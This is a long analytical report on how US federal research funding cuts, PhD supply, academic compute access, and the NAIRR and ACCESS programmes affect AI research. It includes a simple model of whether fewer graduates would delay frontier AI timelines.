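The labs have been publishing less for some time. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, according to Nolan. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. The study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute found that researchers who moved permanently from a university to a company published 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, while their patents rose more than sixfold.

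Secrecy also hides what the labs have invented themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs have taken more or less from universities than it appears.

The labs' publishing less may also be making university research less useful to them. Academics used to learn from company papers which problems were still unsolved. Now a PhD student can spend two years on a method that several labs already have.

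## What earlier funding shocks did to research, training and companies

Economists have found that past cuts to federal research funding led to fewer start-ups and fewer important papers, and that companies did less research when there were fewer relevant PhDs to hire. Changes in funding took eight years or more to affect the wider economy. Much of this evidence comes from medicine and manufacturing, so only some of it applies to AI.

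### Researchers whose field lost money

In 2004 DARPA cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) begin *Cutting the Innovation Engine* with that cut and ask what researchers do when federal money for their subject suddenly falls.

The study linked records of everyone paid from a research grant at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017 to tax records, patents and publications. It then identified narrow federal programmes, each covering one subject, whose funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. It compared about 1,300 people who had relied on one of these programmes with about 16,700 people whose programmes had no such cut. Because the money later came back, the cuts probably had more to do with politics than with a subject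 becoming less promising.

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that had any | +29% |
| Publications | −15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | −80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |

Only about 0.23% of these researchers founded a high-tech company in a given year, so the fall is small in absolute terms, at about two fewer founders a year for every 1,000 researchers. Babina and colleagues count as a founder anyone who worked at such a company in its first year. The effect was strongest among graduate students and postdocs.

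The papers that were never published tended to be basic research that other scientists would have cited often, and the extra patents were cited less than usual. Companies also owned more of the patents. Babina and colleagues think the source of the money explains much of this, since companies usually claim rights to the research they pay for and federal agencies usually don't. So private money replaced some of the lost funding, but the research became less open.

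It is less clear whether cuts push people into company jobs. In an earlier version, *The Color of Money*, the same economists found that researchers with a smaller share of federal funding were more likely to join an established company, but in the 2023 article they report no consistent effect on jobs at older companies.

The publication results cover only biomedical journals. NIH paid for 64% of federally funded university research in those years and NSF for 14%, according to *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025). Unlike the cuts of 2025 and 2026, the earlier cuts were brief and hit one subject at a time, though they were deeper than the cut to CISE. A researcher could apply to another programme, which is harder when nearly all of NSF is making fewer awards.

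### A simulation of a 40% cut

Research money is spread very unevenly among professors. At Boston University in FY2024, 13% of the 911 science, engineering and medical faculty led projects that accounted for 54% of research spending. Another 35% had less than $100,000 each, including overheads, which is enough to support little more than one PhD student.

Brown (2026), in *The Potential for an Innovation Winter*, used these figures to simulate what a 40% cut, which Congress rejected, would do to 146 research-intensive engineering schools. Brown used the Boston University data to fit a mathematical model of how professors win and spend grants, then applied the model to each school's average funding.

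In the model, at least half the faculty have less than $100,000 a year at 26 schools before the cut and at 69 schools, or 47% of the total, after it. (Brown's abstract describes this as a rise "from 26 to 47 percent", but 26 schools are only 18% of the total.) The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The number rises only to 36 if the cut mainly reduces how much research each professor can manage, and to 82 if the richest universities lose the least.

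The simulation probably exaggerates the harm. It removes 40% of all research money, including what companies and universities provide, although the federal government pays for only 55% of university research. A 40% cut in federal money alone would remove about 22% of the total. Brown also credits each shared grant entirely to the professor who leads it, so some of the professors he counts as nearly unfunded may be working on a colleague's grant. And he assumes that every school divides money among its professors the way Boston University does.

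The model still helps show how a department could lose research groups faster than it loses money. A professor whose funding falls from $150,000 to $90,000 may have to stop taking students, even though 60% of the money remains.

### Whether companies need the people or the papers

Universities provide companies with trained researchers, published papers and patented inventions. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of these three on 3,372 publicly traded US companies between 1986 and 2015.

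They first determined which PhDs were relevant to which company by using a language model to compare dissertations with the company's patents. For instance, Arifur Rahman's MIT dissertation on the wiring inside chips closely matched several patents held by the chipmaker Lattice, which hired him soon afterwards. But a dissertation counted as relevant even if its author never worked for the company.

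A promising technology can attract both federal grants and company money, which makes it look as if one caused the other. To avoid this problem, Arora and colleagues used only the changes in agency budgets predicted by the party balance of the congressional subcommittees responsible for them. Budgets tended to be larger when a subcommittee had more Democrats, and party balance should be unrelated to how promising a technology is.

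The table shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ from one another.

| What the company did | More relevant PhDs | More relevant university patents |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | +53% | −51% |
| Scientific papers | +22% | −33% |
| Leading scientists employed | +9% | −8% |
| Research and development spending | +33% | −38% |

Published papers had almost no effect on any of these. University patents seem to have reduced companies' own research, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete with those companies. The effect on spending is uncertain.

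One standard deviation is a very large change here, about 9,700 more relevant dissertations when the average company has 6,400. A more realistic change would be a 15% fall in relevant PhDs, which matches the fall in new computer science PhD students in 2025. According to the paper's equation, this would have a much smaller effect, reducing a company's patents by about 5%. The effect was about 50% larger for technological leaders, the tenth of companies with the most novel patents.

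Papers may still matter. Arora and colleagues related each company's research to the papers available a year earlier, giving less weight to older ones, so they could easily have missed a paper that became useful after ten years. They also looked for differences between companies, so if a published method made every company 10% more productive, their calculation would attribute the gain to a good year for everyone, not to the paper.

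A later version of the paper, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, makes the claim more cautiously. It reports "little direct contemporaneous response on average" to papers, but a stronger response in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier. *Management Science* had accepted this version by April 2026, according to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026).

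Other research also suggests that ideas can spread without the people who had them. Arora and colleagues cite Myers and Lanahan's study of Energy Department grants, which found that every patent by a grant recipient led to three more by others. *Innovations and (Shocks to) Industry-Academia Collaboration* (Jiao, Lyandres and Ren, 2026) found that companies linked to a university produced fewer and weaker innovations after the university had to retract papers. This suggests that companies use the papers, although a retraction could also damage relations between the company and the university.

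The evidence that companies benefit from trained people is stronger. Besides their own results, Arora and colleagues cite a study by Tartari and Stern, which found that more federal money for universities led to more start-ups nearby, while more money for national laboratories did not. A likely reason is that universities also train people. If so, moving a grant from a university to a national laboratory could reduce its benefit to companies even if the research stayed the same.

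### How long the effects took

The best evidence on timing comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), *The Returns to Government R&D*, revised in December 2025. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made 257 large changes to the research budgets of five agencies between 1947 and 2019. They set aside 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, and tracked what happened in the 15 years after the others.

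The table shows what followed an increase in non-defence research budgets.

| Outcome | Years after the increase |
|---|---|
| More people working in research | 3 to 8 |
| More new books on technology | 3 to 8 |
| More valuable patents | 7 to 13 |
| More new science and engineering PhDs | From 7 or 8, with a peak around 10 |
| Higher business productivity | 8 to 15 |

A 1% increase in the government's total stock of research eventually led companies to produce about 0.2% more from the same amount of labour and equipment.

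Part of the delay came from slow spending. Agencies' research spending hardly changed in the first year and a half after Congress approved the money, and it peaked after about six years. A cut can take effect much faster, because an agency can stop paying for a grant on the day it decides to. The number of PhDs could therefore change sooner after the recent cuts than the table suggests, though students already in training would still delay the effect.

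The method would also miss most of what happened at NSF in FY2026, because Fieldhouse and Mertens measure what Congress appropriated rather than what agencies awarded.

About two thirds of the 257 funding changes were increases, and Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that a cut has the same effect in reverse. That may be too optimistic if a research group takes longer to rebuild than to shut down. Much of the evidence comes from NASA, whose budget rose and fell sharply around the Moon landings. When they left NASA out, the estimated rise in productivity was similar but much less certain.

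They found no clear long-term effect of defence research on productivity. Secrecy might keep its results from spreading, or the results might take more than 15 years to spread. Either explanation would matter for AI, because the Defense Department spends more on core AI research than NSF does.

### Average and marginal returns

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that an extra dollar in the government's stock of non-defence research added $1.40 to $2.10 to the economy's yearly output, a return of 140% to 210%. (An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150% to 300%.) In their 2025 paper, they compare the newer estimate with other economists' estimates of 67% for all US research and development and 55% for private research.

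These returns are very high, but they are averages, calculated by dividing total benefit by total cost. They don't show how much benefit would be lost from a particular cut. That depends on the marginal return, which is the benefit from the last dollar spent and can be much higher or lower than the average.

Suppose an agency funds five grants of $1 million each, in the order in which reviewers ranked them.

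| Reviewers' rank | Eventual benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | $5 million |
| 3 | $3 million |
| 4 | $1.5 million |
| 5 | $0.5 million |

The grants produce $20 million in total, or $4 million each on average. If the agency drops the lowest-ranked grant, it saves $1 million and the public loses only $0.5 million, so the cut is worth making even though the average return is excellent.

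That works only if reviewers can tell which grants will do well. If their ranking is no better than chance, dropping the lowest-ranked grant costs $4 million on average. If officials instead cut grants by topic, they may end the best one and lose half the total benefit.

A study of drug research helps show how well reviewers judge grant proposals. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li, Bhaven Sampat and Clancy used reviewers' scores from 27 years of NIH grants to identify the lowest-ranked 40%, which a much smaller NIH would not have funded. They then searched the patents of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 for links to those grants.

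Just over half of the drugs (286) had a patent that cited at least one paper from a low-ranked grant. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* quotes the researchers' warning that such a citation doesn't mean the drug "could never have been developed" without the research. They therefore also used a stricter test, which required at least a quarter of a drug's patent citations to go to papers from low-ranked grants. Only 65 drugs (12%) passed it. But the researchers didn't count research that influenced a drug through other research, or any treatments other than small-molecule drugs.

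Direct acknowledgements in patents are more useful for judging marginal returns. Forty drugs had patents that directly acknowledged NIH money, and 14 of those drugs had patents that acknowledged a low-ranked grant. Low-ranked grants were therefore linked to 35% of the drugs and made up 40% of the grants, which is about what one would expect if reviewers' scores didn't predict success at all. The numbers are small, and a drug can acknowledge several grants. But the drugs linked to low-ranked grants were no less valuable than the others, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*.

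If NSF's reviewers are no better than NIH's at judging which proposals are most promising, the last grants NSF funds return about as much as its average grant. The proposals that just missed out when NSF's success rate fell in FY2025 were probably about as promising as many that were funded. The 2025 terminations and the UCLA freeze didn't even follow reviewers' rankings, so there is little reason to think they removed only the least useful research.

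None of this evidence measures the return on NSF's AI grants. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a good result from one government programme may not be typical of public research, and that the average return on all research doesn't show how government funding compares with private funding.

### Whether the results apply to AI

The finding about trained people is the most likely to apply to AI. Arora and colleagues found that a larger supply of relevant PhDs led to more company research in every industry they examined, including computing and software. But their data stop in 2015 and cover only listed companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. They also measure research largely by patents, a poor measure for a lab that keeps its methods secret.

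Papers may matter more in AI than in the average industry. Arora and colleagues name AI as an exception to the long decline of basic research in large companies. Companies wrote 10% of the papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference, in 2004 and 30% in 2016. A company with many researchers can do more of its own basic research, but it can also understand and use other people's papers more easily. That second ability fits the stronger response to papers among companies near the technological frontier and the speed with which Meta and OpenAI adopted university methods such as FlashAttention.

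The delay between a funding cut and its effects is probably different too. A new drug has to go through years of trials, while an AI lab can test a published method within days and use it in its next model, so losing a good idea could affect AI within a year or two, much sooner than in medicine. But training a researcher takes as long in AI as in most other sciences, and some AI ideas, such as reinforcement learning, took decades to become useful.

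The effect on private funding is the hardest to apply to the current cuts. If business funding for university computing research rose by 29%, as private funding did in Babina and colleagues' study, it would add about $55 million a year, about a third of the $170 million that CISE may have lost. AI companies could easily give more, but in the past companies didn't increase their overall research when the government spent less. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research moved in the same direction as federal spending, rising by up to 20 cents for every extra federal dollar. By that ratio, CISE's cut would reduce company research by at most $34 million, far too little to affect a frontier lab.

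DARPA's 2004 cut resembles the current cuts more closely than anything these economists measured. It removed 43% of a large budget for university computer science at a time when officials expected companies to pay more. Babina and colleagues use it only as an introductory example and don't report its effects separately. Tracing the students and research groups that DARPA stopped funding would give much better evidence of what to expect now.

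## How much computing power academic researchers have

In 2024 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for a few days at a time. OpenAI has the equivalent of more than a million. This gap opened years before the 2025 cuts. The government has since put new money into computer access for researchers, but little of it pays the PhD students who would use the computers.

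### Four GPUs at a time

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figures, from an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions around the world. For a single experiment, better-equipped respondents could use four GPUs for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Only 10% could use H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. Two thirds rated their institution's computers three out of five or lower, and one respondent complained of waiting up to two or three days to use them.

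The sample is small, and it isn't random because the survey spread through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. People who were short of GPUs may have been keener to answer. But nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since, and Allen and Taufer were still relying on this one in November 2026.

In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computing power from cloud companies, in large part because renting is more expensive than buying. A machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Electricity for the purchased machine might add $50,000, and the university also has to provide a machine room and technicians.

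### Compared with a frontier lab

Frontier labs don't say how much computing power they used to train their latest models, so any comparison needs an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. If OpenAI uses a tenth of that for 90 days to train one model, a researcher with four A100s would need more than 23,000 years to do the same amount of computing. This calculation uses tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, in which H100s trained models a little over twice as fast as A100s. If the real training run is only a tenth as large, the researcher would still need more than 2,000 years.

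Pooling academic machines wouldn't help much. If each of the 20,604 full-time computing PhD students in the United States had four A100s, together they would have about 2% of OpenAI's computing power.

The gap is also widening. University computing clusters grow by about 18% a year, according to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025). At that rate they double in about four years, while the computing power used to train notable AI models doubles in about five months.

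Researchers were worried about academics' access to computing power years before the cuts. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which Ahmed and Wahed described a "de-democratisation" of AI research.

The cuts can have only slightly widened the gap in computing power between universities and AI labs. CISE lost at most about $170 million in FY2026. At the survey's price of $130,000 for a machine with four H100s, that money would have bought about 5,200 chips, which is 0.3% of OpenAI's total but enough to give 1,300 PhD students four each. NSF could therefore do a lot for ordinary academic research at modest cost, although it could never have kept universities level with the labs.

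### What researchers can do with a few GPUs

Most academic AI research doesn't involve training a large model from scratch. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, says thousands of researchers and students adapt or run existing models, which typically takes four to eight H100 GPUs. Few need hundreds of GPUs for weeks.

Academics with limited computing power can still build the smallest general-purpose models, though Stanford HAI has argued that they can't complete even basic projects that involve building small ones. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for several published models and calculated how long full training would take. The table shows their results for Pythia, a family of open language models.

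| Parameters | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 |

These times depend on good software. With standard settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would have taken 41 days on four A100s instead of 18.

But research usually takes more than one training run. To test a new method, a student might train three copies of a model with it and three without. Those six runs would take 108 days on four A100s for the 1-billion-parameter model, and nearly three years for the largest model in the table.

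Theoretical research needs few or no GPUs. A handful is enough to adapt an open model, test its behaviour or study its inner workings, and researchers can also develop more efficient methods on small models. Universities can't train anything close to a frontier model, or test whether a method that works on a small model still works on a model thousands of times larger. They may also be unable to reproduce or challenge AI labs' claims, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out. More GPUs would only partly solve that problem, because the labs also keep their data, code and best models private.

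Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what the field loses when few groups can afford careful experiments. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers first attributed much of its performance to the way it learned from matching and mismatched pairs. About three years after its release, more controlled experiments showed that this mattered less than they had thought.

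Academics who lack the computing power to train a large model can still study and adapt an open one. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, which will build fully open models for scientific research.

The effect of limited computing power on the quality of research is less clear. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed US AI researchers for *Resource Democratization*, and the answers contradicted the popular view that computing power is the main barrier. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that institutions with more total processing power tended to produce papers with more citations, although the number of GPUs mattered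 much less. Neither comparison of papers shows cause and effect, since well-equipped institutions usually have more staff and money too.

### How ACCESS and NAIRR share out machine time

Researchers who need more computing power than their university can offer can apply to two national programmes. One, ACCESS, which NSF started in 2022, gives out time on shared supercomputers and other systems. Small requests, enough for a first project, get quick approval, while large ones go through competitive review. By June 2026, ACCESS had given time to 58,952 users. AI-related project activity had grown tenfold since the programme began, so AI researchers probably face more competition for its GPUs.

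Researchers at R1 universities, the official category for universities that do the most research, made up about 71% of the users of these national systems between 2014 and 2023. They used roughly three quarters of the computing time, Allen and Taufer report. The average R1 user therefore got only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. R1 researchers' large share of the time comes mostly from who applies and gets approved, rather than from how much time each person receives.

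The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It offers GPUs, datasets, and credits for cloud services and AI models, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026). Federal agencies provide some of these, and companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, and Microsoft provide the rest. Researchers apply in a monthly cycle that is separate from NSF's grant competitions, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (Granted, 2026).

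The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or around 30 a month. Demand was much larger than that number suggests. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner in the pilot, mentions requests for 100 million GPU hours. OpenMined took this as a sign that computing power was available, but requests only measure what researchers want. OpenAI's data centres could supply that many GPU hours in about two and a half days.

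Companies also help academics directly, and *After the Award* (2026) lists support programmes run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Researchers can use credits to test closed models, though a lab that supplies the credits has an interest in the results.

Donations could shrink when companies run short of chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his teams wanted more GPUs and that "we're all supply constrained."

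### A permanent NAIRR and regional hubs

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR Operations Center with its counterpart in Texas. The centre will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the organisations that provide machines, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

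The award doesn't cover research or new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore has a permanent office but still relies on other organisations for its GPUs. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited proposals for the centre in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

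NSF's $100 million programme of regional AI hubs does not pay for computers. Under the rules in NSF's *State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), each hub typically gets $4 million to $12 million over five years for technical staff, coordination and training, and its members have to raise all the money for computers from states, universities, companies or donors. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell have said they intend to support hubs. NSF expects to make about ten awards, at most one per state or region, and the first proposals were due on 4 November 2026.

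This favours states that already have machines. In August, University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) announced a system in New York, calling it the country's most powerful academic research computer. States that have historically won little NSF money start from a weaker position. Their R1 universities spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research in FY2024, compared with $14.9 million at R1 universities elsewhere, according to Allen and Taufer. NSF asks hubs to serve smaller institutions and community colleges, which could benefit if their state can raise the money.

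The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027. NSF will have to renew it, replace it or move its work into NAIRR. Allen and Taufer ask whether national computing programmes will still serve computing research outside AI. Their concern is reasonable now that both of NSF's new programmes focus on AI.

### Whether federal money for computing has grown

While NSF has made fewer grants, access to computers has expanded more visibly than any other part of federal support for academic AI. Besides the hubs and the Operations Center, NSF helped pay for Nexus, an AI supercomputer that Georgia Tech (2026) opened to researchers across the country in October. The administration's FY2027 request would cut CISE deeply but includes $81 million to continue building a large national computing facility.

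The total increase is hard to establish. In June 2026 the supercomputing news site HPCwire reported that NAIRR's funds had doubled, but NSF's published figures don't confirm it. NSF promises in its FY2027 request to take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but doesn't give an amount. The Operations Center costs only about $7 million a year. The $400 million that NSF has pledged to the Genesis Mission is for remotely run laboratories, not NAIRR. Since NAIRR consists largely of contributed machine time and credits, the reported doubling could refer to the value of those contributions.

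More spending on computers could come at the expense of grants. CISE's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds shared computing, spent $249 million in FY2025 (NSF 2026), more than a quarter of CISE's budget. If NSF protected all of that spending while cutting CISE by $170 million, the rest of the directorate would lose about 23% of its budget, instead of the 17% it would lose if the cut were spread evenly.

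### Machine time without paid students

Students cost more than the GPUs they use. A machine with four H100s costs about $130,000, while one student's stipend over five years, at the median of $36,000 a year, totals $180,000 before tuition and overheads. A professor who loses a grant but is awarded computing time through NAIRR may therefore have plenty of GPUs but nobody to run the experiments.

Many computing PhD students are funded mainly by their universities, including those who have moved from a grant to a teaching job. Computing time is still useful to these students, and a shortage of GPUs may be a bigger problem for them than a lack of living support.

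Academic researchers also need technical help. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), an expert warned that GPU clusters "by themselves are not enough" without someone who knows how to use them. Companies often hire these specialists away, leaving some departments dependent on one person. The hubs could help most with staffing, because NSF will pay for these positions.

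Technical staff don't replace PhD students. The Operations Center's $7 million a year would cover stipends for about 190 students, and the hubs' $100 million, spread over five years, would cover about 560 more. Whether funding stipends would be a better use of the money depends on how many researchers have students but too few GPUs, which nobody seems to have measured.

Professors without students could use AI agents to run experiments that students would once have run, which could make computing time more valuable to these professors. Universities might then keep publishing AI research while training fewer people for AI labs to hire.

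## Whether the effects arrive in time to change frontier timelines

A student who missed out on a PhD place in autumn 2026 would have graduated in 2031 or 2032. Some prominent forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the shortage of graduates will come too late to slow frontier AI. If AI doesn't reach that point until the late 2030s, the shortage could delay it, probably by weeks or months unless the number of graduates falls much further than admissions so far suggest.

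### What forecasters expect

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for roughly the point at which a lab would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

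METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest influence on frontier timelines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely with AI's help.

These forecasts change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, also forecasts an earlier milestone, when a lab would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. His median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, his median was November 2027.

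The table shows the August coding forecasts from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026). The forecasts assume that labs go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | Even odds by | 10% chance it comes after |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | October 2070 |

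All three have since shortened their timelines, but the last column shows how seriously they took the possibility of a long wait only three months earlier.

One of their simpler methods shows how much the dates depend on the assumed rate of progress. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made lab programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled only once a year, the date would be late 2030.

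Several economists give reasons why progress could take longer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI would speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

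The actual productivity gain per point seems to be below 15%. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is a compound gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so it could pass 15% soon.

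They list several things that could slow AI down, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, a lack of good data, and political opposition. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. One of the economists, Basil Halperin, argues that the economy may grow too slowly to sustain ever larger AI research budgets.

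Cunningham and colleagues also report forecasts from both ends of the range. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. Both groups answered more than a year before METR's findings about Anthropic.

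### A simple model of lab staff

If AI does take longer, the effect of the cuts depends on how many of the labs' recruits go missing and how much the labs need them. Two equations give a rough idea:

- Staff next year = staff who stay + new hires
- Research output = compute^a × staff^(1−a)

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output depends on compute. If a is 0.5, a 1% rise in either compute or staff raises output by about 0.5%.

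Suppose that 15% fewer people graduate with US PhDs, that these graduates make up 20% of the labs' hires, that *a* is 0.5, and that the labs don't replace the missing recruits. The 15% matches the fall in new computer science PhD students in 2025, but the 20% and the 0.5 are guesses.

Hiring then falls by 3% (15% of 20%). Once its members have turned over, the workforce is also 3% smaller. Output is 0.97^0.5, or 98.5%, of what it would have been, so progress is about 1.5% slower. A decade's worth of progress takes a little under two months longer.

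The full effect takes years to build. If a lab stays the same size and 15% of its staff leave each year, the shortfall reaches 1.7% of its staff after five years and 2.4% after ten.

The table changes the assumptions and shows the results after the workforce has turned over.

| Assumptions | Fewer staff | Slower progress | Extra time per decade of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer graduates, 20% of hires, a = 0.5 | 3% | 1.5% | 1.8 months |
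| Same, but graduates are 5% of hires | 0.75% | 0.4% | 2 weeks |
| Same, but graduates are 50% of hires | 7.5% | 3.8% | 5 months |
| Same, but 40% fewer graduates | 8% | 4.1% | 5 months |
| Same, but a = 0.8 | 3% | 0.6% | 3 weeks |
| Same, but a = 0.2 | 3% | 2.4% | 3 months |
| 40% fewer graduates, 50% of hires, a = 0.5 | 20% | 10.6% | 14 months |

The model multiplies the fall in graduates by their share of hires, so the two matter equally, and a long delay requires both to be large. The share is especially uncertain. On the earlier rough estimate, new US computing PhDs make up only about 3% to 7% of hires at leading AI companies, so the assumed 20% has to include people who join a lab after some years elsewhere or who have PhDs in other fields.

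The last column also assumes that labs have stopped growing, but OpenAI's research and engineering staff have been roughly doubling every year, and Anthropic's have grown even faster. If a lab doubles its staff every year but always has 3% fewer people than it otherwise would, it reaches any given size only about 16 days late. A 20% shortfall delays it by four months, and the delay stays constant over time. No lab can double every year for long, though, so the table is a better guide to the later 2030s than to the next few years.

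### Whether people or compute limits progress

Labs' spending is some evidence about a, which measures how much output responds to staff. Labs pay for researchers and chips but not for published research, so the share of their spending that goes to people should roughly match a.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay. On that estimate, *a* would be about 0.67, and progress in the main case would slow by 1.0% instead of 1.5%.

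Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a model in which labour matters slightly more than compute (Tadepalli 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). In that model, a is 0.45 and progress is 1.7% slower. The difference between these two estimates of a matters much less than the uncertainty about who the labs hire.

A fixed a may be wrong for AI research, though, because it implies that a lab can always replace researchers with chips, needing gradually more chips for each further researcher lost. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, using data on labs' compute and wages. In their first model, the two were good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became strong complements,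 so more of one was of little use without more of the other.

If the second result is right, the effect of losing 3% of staff depends on which input is scarce. A lab with too few chips to test its ideas would lose almost nothing, while one with idle chips could lose the full 3%. Both researchers later joined Cunningham's team, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

Experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. But labs offer a few researchers enormous pay, which suggests that labs can't simply buy chips instead.

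Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also treat people as a limit on AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they expected that, leaving aside any help from AI, progress would slow as growth in labs' human labour and training compute slowed.

### AI that does AI research

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

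The central estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the central estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate still surprised people who follow this closely, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

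Tadepalli argues that METR overstates AI's share of the acceleration. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a lab has good reason to buy more compute to test them. He calculates that this extra compute would bring AI's share below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli is writing about all the compute a lab uses for research, so both could be right.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI does a good deal of the work. The company says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees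 4x more productive* also doubts the staff's fourfold estimate, arguing that AI is very unlikely to help as much as having every employee work four times as fast.

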